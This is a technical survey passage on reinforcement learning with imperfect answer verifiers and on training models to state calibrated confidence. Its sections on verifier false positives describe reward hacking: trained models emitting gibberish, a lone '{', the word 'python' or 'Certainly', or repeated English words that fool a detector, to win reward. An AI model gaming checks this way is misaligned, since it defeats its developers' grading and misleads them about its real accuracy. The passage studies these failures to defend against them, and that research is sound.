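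### Errors tied to a form of answer

Verifier errors usually follow a pattern. Verifiers reject correct answers written as sets, full sentences or unreduced fractions, and a model can learn to avoid these forms. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on the question or on a property of the answer. They trained the models Qwen3-1.7B and Olmo 3 7B on sums with several decimal numbers. With an accurate verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%.

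Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning. A verifier that rejected correct answers containing the LaTeX code for a displayed formula, which the models otherwise tended to use, also mostly delayed it. The models first stopped using the code and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as with an accurate verifier.

In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-negative rate started close to 100%. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the Olmo model learned to confuse the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay.

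A model can work around a false negative only if the verifier would accept a different answer. Egashira and colleagues argue, but did not test, that if a verifier rejects every answer in a domain, training there can only plateau because they all get the same reward.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment with hedges either, but these results suggest that if a verifier rejected "probably 12" and accepted "12", the model would learn to drop the hedge, as it can drop the LaTeX code. Accuracy would recover, so a developer who watched only accuracy would see a short delay and no lasting harm. But the model would have stopped marking its doubtful answers, and unlike the loss of the LaTeX code, this would deprive readers of information about how far to trust an answer.

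Abstentions are more like answers in a domain where the verifier rejects everything. An abstention never matches a reference answer, however the model words it, so the model can't switch to a wording that the verifier accepts.

The rules that Xu and colleagues use extract the answer from a marked box and ignore the surrounding text, and TinyV relies on the same extraction. A hedge outside the box therefore does not affect the reward, but "probably 12" inside the box may be marked wrong. A second verifier would help only if it accepted hedges inside the box. Even then, it would not reward accurate hedging, which requires a reward based on stated confidence.

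### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the verifier errs can also adjust the rewards without rechecking each answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

The backward correction solves the equation for the average reward. If $\tilde r$ is the verifier's mark, 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

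$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - g}{1-f-g}$$

With $f=0.2$ and $g=0.1$, an accepted answer gets 1.286 and a rejected one gets −0.143. A correct answer then averages $0.8\times1.286-0.2\times0.143=1$ and a wrong one averages 0, just as with a perfect verifier. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and it amplifies chance variation when $J$ is small. At $J=0.1$, an accepted answer gets 10 more than a rejected one, instead of 1 more.

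The forward correction reweights the answers so that the average update points in the right direction, and it requires only the false-negative rate $f$. One such weighting is $f$ for an accepted answer and $f-1$ for a rejected one, which gives +0.2 and −0.8 at $f=0.2$. A correct answer's average weight is then $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$ and a wrong answer's is $-J$, so the gap between them is $J$ for any false-positive rate.

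To estimate $f$ during training, Cai and colleagues send about 10% of the rejected answers to a small verifier. In the example of 1,000 answers, that would be about 48 of the 484 rejected. If eight of those 48 are correct, then about 81 of the 484 are correct, and $f$ is $81/(516+81)$, or about 14%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) instead estimates one pair of rates for the whole data set from a small labelled sample.

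Both corrections have to come after GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, because standardising would otherwise cancel them. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when they added false negatives that depended on format. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* gained up to 6.7 points on maths with reward models.

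These methods cannot identify which rejected answers are correct. For one question with random errors, the uncorrected update is too weak but points in the right direction on average. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. The correction can matter more when error rates differ between questions, but then a single error rate for the whole data set is wrong for most questions.

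The corrections also assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. When Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers as references, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. It would probably fail for hedged answers too. If a verifier rejects every hedged answer, right or wrong, then $f=1$, $g=0$ and $J=0$ for those answers. The marks then don't show which hedged answers are correct, and the only way to find out is to check the answers again.

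### When the second verifier accepts wrong answers

A model can learn to produce whatever a verifier wrongly accepts, so a false-positive rate that looks harmless before training can grow. In one of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models began to write Python-like code with invented outputs, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to otherwise sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off below its normal maximum.

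A verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. A verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low caused training to plateau. One that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at the start but led to a worse final result. The outcome depended on how often the model already showed the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour tended to occur with correct answers.

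A second verifier is particularly exposed to this problem because it checks every wrong answer that the rules reject. If it accepts a meaningless answer, that answer counts as correct even though the rules rejected it. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, after about 450 training steps, the model began giving answers that the fine-tuned verifier wrongly accepted, such as a single symbol like "{" or a long string of gibberish. The training reward rose sharply, while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell steeply.

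Huang and colleagues tested many verifiers with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer. One small Qwen maths model accepted 77.9% of the answers that contained only an explanation-like phrase. Larger models usually accepted fewer bad answers, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen maths model still accepted 37.8% of the explanation-like phrases. The 3-billion-parameter xVerify, which gives a verdict without reasoning first, accepted at most 1.1% in any of the six categories listed in the main results. In training, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's on average.

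The off-the-shelf DeepSeek model that produced the 2.3-point gain accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols. The model being trained never exploited this flaw, perhaps because it was too weak to find it, so the verifier might be unsafe for training a stronger model. TinyV also gives its verdict directly, which may make it harder to fool, but Gupta and Joshi point out that its false-positive rate is unreported.

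In another case in the survey, with a language model as the judge, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". With a different judge, five of ten training runs on maths collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Rescuing correct answers has typically added two or three points, so a developer should give up some of that gain to avoid a verifier that the model can exploit. Occasional access to a reliable verifier helps only partly. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, using one every tenth step meant that improvement was delayed rather than stopping at a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one every second step.

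### Deciding whether to add a second check

The decision depends on three rates, measured by hand on the model's own answers: the rules' false-negative rate $f$, the share $h$ of overlooked correct answers that the second verifier rescues, and the share $k$ of wrong answers that it accepts. If the rules accept almost no wrong answers, the second verifier changes $J$ by

$$fh - k$$

A positive value is the minimum requirement. The thresholds below are stricter. They are a judgement based on the evidence above, and no one has tested them.

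1. Look for a pattern in the overlooked answers. If most of them share one notation, extend the rules, which is cheaper and gives the model nothing new to exploit.
2. Measure $f$ separately for plain answers, full sentences and hedged answers. If the rules reject nearly all correct answers of one form, fix that even when the overall rate is low.
3. Add the second verifier only if $fh$ is at least twice the upper end of the 95% interval for $k$. The margin allows for false positives that become more common during training.
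4. Test the verifier with empty answers, single symbols, gibberish and stock openings. Choose another one if it accepts any of these more than very rarely.
5. If no verifier passes, keep the rules. Try the forward correction if the remaining errors look random, and leave out the kinds of question for which $J$ is close to zero.
6. During training, have an independent grader mark about 1,000 fresh answers at each checkpoint. Stop if the training reward rises and the independent score doesn't.

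The verifier from the first example fails the third step. It accepts half of the correct answers that the rules missed, so $fh$ is $0.14\times0.5=0.07$. It also accepted 12 of 400 wrong answers, which gives an upper limit of about 5.2% for $k$, and $fh$ is less than twice that limit, 0.104. A verifier that accepted 80% of the missed answers and 4 of the 400 wrong ones would pass, because $fh$ would be 0.112 and twice the upper limit for $k$ would be 0.051. If the rules missed only 5% of correct answers, $fh$ would drop to 0.04 and even this better verifier would not be worth adding.

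## Training stated confidence when some correct answers are marked wrong

Even a perfect verifier does not train a model to report doubt, because the reward for a correct answer is the same however confident the model was. Developers can add a reward for accurate stated confidence, but they compute it from the verifier's marks. If the verifier marks correct answers wrong, the model learns to state too little confidence.

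### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose a model gives an answer and then states a probability $q$ that the answer is correct. Let $a$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score is the squared difference, $(q-a)^2$, and lower is better. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one stated with 10% confidence scores 0.01.

If the model is right with probability $p$, the average cost is

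$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q=p$. The model therefore does best by stating its actual chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The absolute difference $|q-a|$ is not proper, because at $p=0.8$ the average penalty is 0.32 for stating 80% but only 0.20 for stating 100%.

The Brier score has a loophole if nothing else counts, because a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence costs nothing. When Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), also rewards correctness:

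$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

A model that states $q=p$ now receives an average reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't always reward this. Its average reward is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which receives 0, scores higher than an honest attempt. In a guessing game with five options, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while one trained with the Brier score guessed right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic version did not collapse like this on ordinary factual questions.

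### A fifth of the correct answers marked wrong

In training, $a$ records whether the verifier accepted the answer, not whether the answer was correct. If a model is right 80% of the time and the verifier rejects a fifth of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones, the verifier accepts $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of the answers. Stating 64% confidence earns an average reward of 0.410, while stating the true figure of 80% earns 0.384, so training moves the model towards 64%.

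With a false-negative rate of $f$ and a false-positive rate of $g$, the best figure to state is

$$q^* = p(1-f) + (1-p)g$$

| True chance of being right | Best stated figure, $f=0.2$, $g=0$ | Best stated figure, $f=0.2$, $g=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% | 76.5% |
| 80% | 64% | 66% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 10% | 8% | 17% |

Without false positives, the shortfall is $fp$, so the model is most underconfident on the questions it is most likely to answer correctly. This is the opposite of the overconfidence that people usually worry preference pairs will cause. It matches the result for Yuan's bank-message classifier, which was also trained on a squared error.

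An ordinary calibration test can miss this completely. If the training verifier also grades the test, measured accuracy and stated confidence are both 64%, and the ECE is zero.

The calculation assumes that the verifier's errors are random. Suppose that three quarters of the answers are numbers and one quarter are sets, and that the verifier grades every number correctly but rejects 80% of correct sets. The overall false-negative rate is still 20%, but a model that is right 80% of the time on both will learn to state 80% confidence for numbers and 16% for sets. A reader would take the 16% as doubt about the mathematics, when it mostly reflects the notation. If the verifier accepts another way of writing the same answer, the model may switch to it, as the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiments did, which would remove the underconfidence.

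False negatives also distort the incentive to abstain. One scheme that Damani and colleagues tested for comparison gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". With accurate marks, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when the model's chance of being right is below 50%. If a fifth of correct answers are marked wrong, that threshold rises to 62.5%.

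### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence score. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on 15,000 maths problems. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions so that the training data would include questions the model could not reliably answer.

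| Training data | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The reward accounts for most of the gain in calibration. The HotpotQA model trained on correctness alone had an ECE of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was prompted to analyse its doubts. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without writing an analysis. RLCR helped the newer Qwen3-8B less, with an ECE on HotpotQA of 0.36 under the ordinary reward and 0.23 under RLCR.

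Exact string matching marked the answers in both training and the test, which weakens the ECE of 0.03. For example, one question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. Exact matching fails that answer, so the reward is highest at zero confidence, even though many readers would accept the answer. If exact matching rejected a tenth of the correct answers in the test, the model's real accuracy would be about 69% instead of 62.1%, and it would be roughly 7 points underconfident despite its low ECE.

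Damani and colleagues found that verifier errors in maths could be common enough to make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. This was sensible, but the maths results therefore don't show how false negatives affect RLCR.

The HotpotQA version of RLCR was underconfident on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, as predicted, but false negatives are probably not the main cause. It was right 91.3% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. A model that accurate can't be overconfident by more than about 9 points on average, so at least 21 of the 30 points must be underconfidence. The maths version was trained with almost no marking errors, yet it had an ECE of 0.34 on the same test with an accuracy of 90.1%. Both versions trained on harder questions, where moderate confidence was appropriate, and may have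 continued to state moderate confidence on easy ones.

### RL-ARC and CREDO

Two methods from 2026 build on RLCR. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two figures, its confidence $q$ in the answer and its confidence $r$ in the reasoning. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$0.4\,(q-r)^2 \ \text{ if the answer is correct}, \qquad 0.15\,r^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

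A correct answer gets the highest reward when the model's confidence in both the answer and the reasoning is high, and a wrong answer gets a larger penalty if the model's confidence in its reasoning was high.

With the extra penalty, the reward is no longer quite proper. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a question and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. If the marks are accurate, it earns the most reward by stating 78% confidence in its answer and 71% in its reasoning. If the verifier rejects a fifth of the correct answers, those figures fall to 61% and 51%. False negatives therefore also train the model to state less confidence in sound reasoning.

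On six maths benchmarks, RL-ARC gave Qwen2.5-7B an ECE of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for RLCR and 0.40 for training on correctness alone. On other kinds of question, the ECEs were 0.16, 0.20 and 0.50 respectively. RL-ARC also recovered most of the maths accuracy that RLCR had lost, scoring 56.5%, compared with 54.8% for RLCR and 56.9% for training on correctness alone.

As a control, Lee and Lee shuffled RL-ARC's confidence figures randomly among the answers. On maths, this raised the ECE only from 0.18 to 0.19, still better than RLCR. Most of RL-ARC's calibration gain over RLCR on maths therefore comes from a better overall spread of confidence figures, not from better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On other kinds of question, shuffling raised the ECE from 0.16 to 0.19, so matching confidence to the answer mattered more there.

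CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. It measures confidence as the probability of the "high" token divided by the sum of both tokens' probabilities. Models that write their confidence as a number tend to use only a few values, such as 0.9 and 0.95, which makes it hard to separate good answers from bad. CREDO's measure varies smoothly, so training can adjust it directly through a supervised squared-error loss. The target for each answer is halfway between its own mark and the average mark of its group, a mixture that Ma and colleagues introduced in their method DCPO.

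| Method (Qwen3-8B) | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, code | ECE, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 60.0% | 0.064 |

Because of the group average, one false negative lowers the target for every answer in its group. Suppose six of eight answers are correct and the verifier accepts five of them. The target for the correct answer it rejects drops from 0.875 to 0.31, the target for the other correct answers drops from 0.875 to 0.81, and the target for the two wrong answers drops from 0.375 to 0.31. Across many groups, the average target equals the verifier's acceptance rate, so the model in the earlier example would again learn to state about 64% confidence on average.

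CREDO also uses confidence to train the answers. It gives extra weight to an answer whose mark differs sharply from the model's confidence, since surprises should be more informative. As a result, the more accurate the model's confidence is, the more strongly CREDO trains it against correct answers that the verifier marks wrong. If the model is 90% confident in each of the six correct answers and 30% confident in each wrong one, the maths settings raise the weight on the overlooked correct answer by 16%, but the weight on the wrong answers by only 1%.

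None of the three papers reports an experiment that deliberately marks some correct answers wrong. The underconfidence predicted here follows mathematically from the rewards, and results from Yuan's classifier support it, but nobody has measured its size in a model trained with RLCR, RL-ARC or CREDO.

### Repairing a preference-trained model

If a model is already overconfident after preference training, a developer can use a simpler method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), by Xiao and colleagues. CFT trains the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions to give the letter of the answer marked correct. It uses ordinary supervised training with a cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confidence in a wrong letter. A second version, RCFT, also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. It repeatedly groups the questions by the model's confidence, measures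 the accuracy in each group, and moves the model's confidence towards that accuracy.

The table gives the ECE as a percentage, on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training.

| Model | Before | CFT | RCFT | ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling | ARC-Challenge, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 14.22 | 3.79 | 4.74 | 2.24 | 3.31 |
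| Olmo 2 7B | 15.55 | 5.44 | 9.89 | 11.60 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.53 | 2.39 | 8.97 | 6.79 | 6.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.10 | 6.51 | 9.79 | 9.91 | 4.24 |

CFT lowered the ECE to between 2.39% and 6.51% and raised accuracy by one to four points. Its advantage over temperature scaling was less clear on unfamiliar questions, where temperature scaling did slightly better on two of the four models. RCFT gives up some calibration for accuracy, which rose by 17 to 23 points on the familiar sources. That gain did not transfer to ARC-Challenge, where RCFT was about as accurate as CFT.

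Xiao and colleagues conclude that both versions preserve the benefits of preference training, but the evidence for CFT is mixed. When GPT-4 compared answers from the CFT models with those from the original models, CFT won 62% of comparisons for Olmo and 52% for Tulu, but only 47% for Mistral and 46% for Vicuna. Xiao and colleagues tested calibration only on multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown whether CFT improves confidence in free-form answers.

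CATTO, by Parikh and colleagues, works during preference training instead of after it. It adds a loss to DPO for every token of both responses:

$$t\,(1-c) + (1-t)\,c$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the model's most likely token, and $t$ is a target. For the chosen response, $t$ is above one half if that token matches the one in the response, and below one half otherwise. For the rejected response, CATTO uses $1-t$ instead, which treats the rejected text as incorrect.

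This makes false negatives worse. Suppose "Green" is the rejected answer, and the model gives it a probability of 0.7 and the next most likely token 0.2. Because "Green" is rejected, the target is 0.38 instead of the 0.62 it would be if "Green" were chosen, so the added loss falls when "Green" becomes less likely. DPO lowers the probability of "Green" only relative to that of the chosen answer, whereas CATTO also lowers it directly.

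The loss is also an absolute difference, which is not a proper score. For any fixed target above one half, it is lowest at full certainty. Parikh and colleagues chose it because the average absolute difference between confidence and correctness is never smaller than the ECE. In their experiments, CATTO reduced the ECE relative to DPO by 2.2 to 7.6 points on familiar data and by 1.5 to 10.4 points on unfamiliar data. Some of this may reflect better answers, since accuracy rose by 3.2 points on average. On familiar data, CATTO's ECE was only 0.2 to 1.2 points lower than that of the best competing method.

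RCFT did much worse in Parikh and colleagues' tests than in Xiao and colleagues' own. In the run that Parikh and colleagues use as an illustration, the ECE was 19.45 after DPO, 18.81 after RCFT and 17.57 with CATTO, so most of the miscalibration remained with either method. The two teams used different models and tasks, and Parikh and colleagues compared CATTO with RCFT but not with plain CFT, which had a lower ECE than RCFT on all four of Xiao and colleagues' models. Parikh and colleagues also report that RCFT takes 18 to 39 times as much compute as DPO. CATTO needs no separate stage, but a developer has to include it in preference training, while CFT works on a model that someone else has already trained.

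Both repairs treat the stored answer as correct. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly but the key is wrong for a tenth of those, CFT will teach the model to be 72% confident. The model would then appear perfectly calibrated on a test with keys from the same source.

In Cal-DPO (2024), "calibrated" refers to the scale of the rewards, so the method isn't a third repair. DPO's margin is the difference between the two answers' rewards, where each reward is $\beta\log g(y)$. Cal-DPO adds terms that pull the chosen response's reward towards a set positive value and the rejected response's reward towards a set negative one. These terms fix the scale of the rewards and discourage the chosen response from becoming less likely. They don't compare the model's confidence with how often the model is right, and they still pull down the probability of a rejected response that is correct.

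### Grading first, then confidence, then a new test

Training stated confidence requires much more accurate grading than training correct answers does. A verifier that rejects 14% of correct answers at random only slows the learning of maths somewhat. The same verifier would teach a model that is right 95% of the time to state about 82%. To keep that shortfall below 2 points, the false-negative rate has to be about 2% or lower. This suggests the following order of work:

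1. Correct the grading, by extending the verifier's rules or adding a second check. For CFT, recheck the answer key, and for CATTO, filter the preference pairs. Leave out any kind of question that the verifier still can't grade reliably.
2. Train the confidence on the corrected marks. If some random false negatives remain and their rate is known, use $1/(1-f)$ instead of 1 as the mark for accepted answers in the Brier term. With $f=0.2$ the mark is 1.25, and its average in the example is $0.64\times1.25=0.80$, the true accuracy. No one seems to have tried this with RLCR.
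3. Retest on about 400 new answers that people or an independent grader have checked without seeing the training verifier's marks. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2 points.

The third step can also identify the cause of any underconfidence. Suppose the model's average stated confidence is 64%. If the training verifier accepts 64% of the answers but the independent check finds that 80% are correct, false negatives are the likely cause. If the verifier also accepts 80%, the cause is something else, possibly training on questions that were too hard.

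A developer who discovers the grading errors only after training does not always have to repeat the training. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. On maths, this predictor matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10. On other kinds of question it did worse, with an ECE of 0.33 or 0.27, depending on its loss, compared with RLCR's 0.25. A developer can retrain such a predictor on corrected marks without changing the answers, but has to run it alongside the original model.
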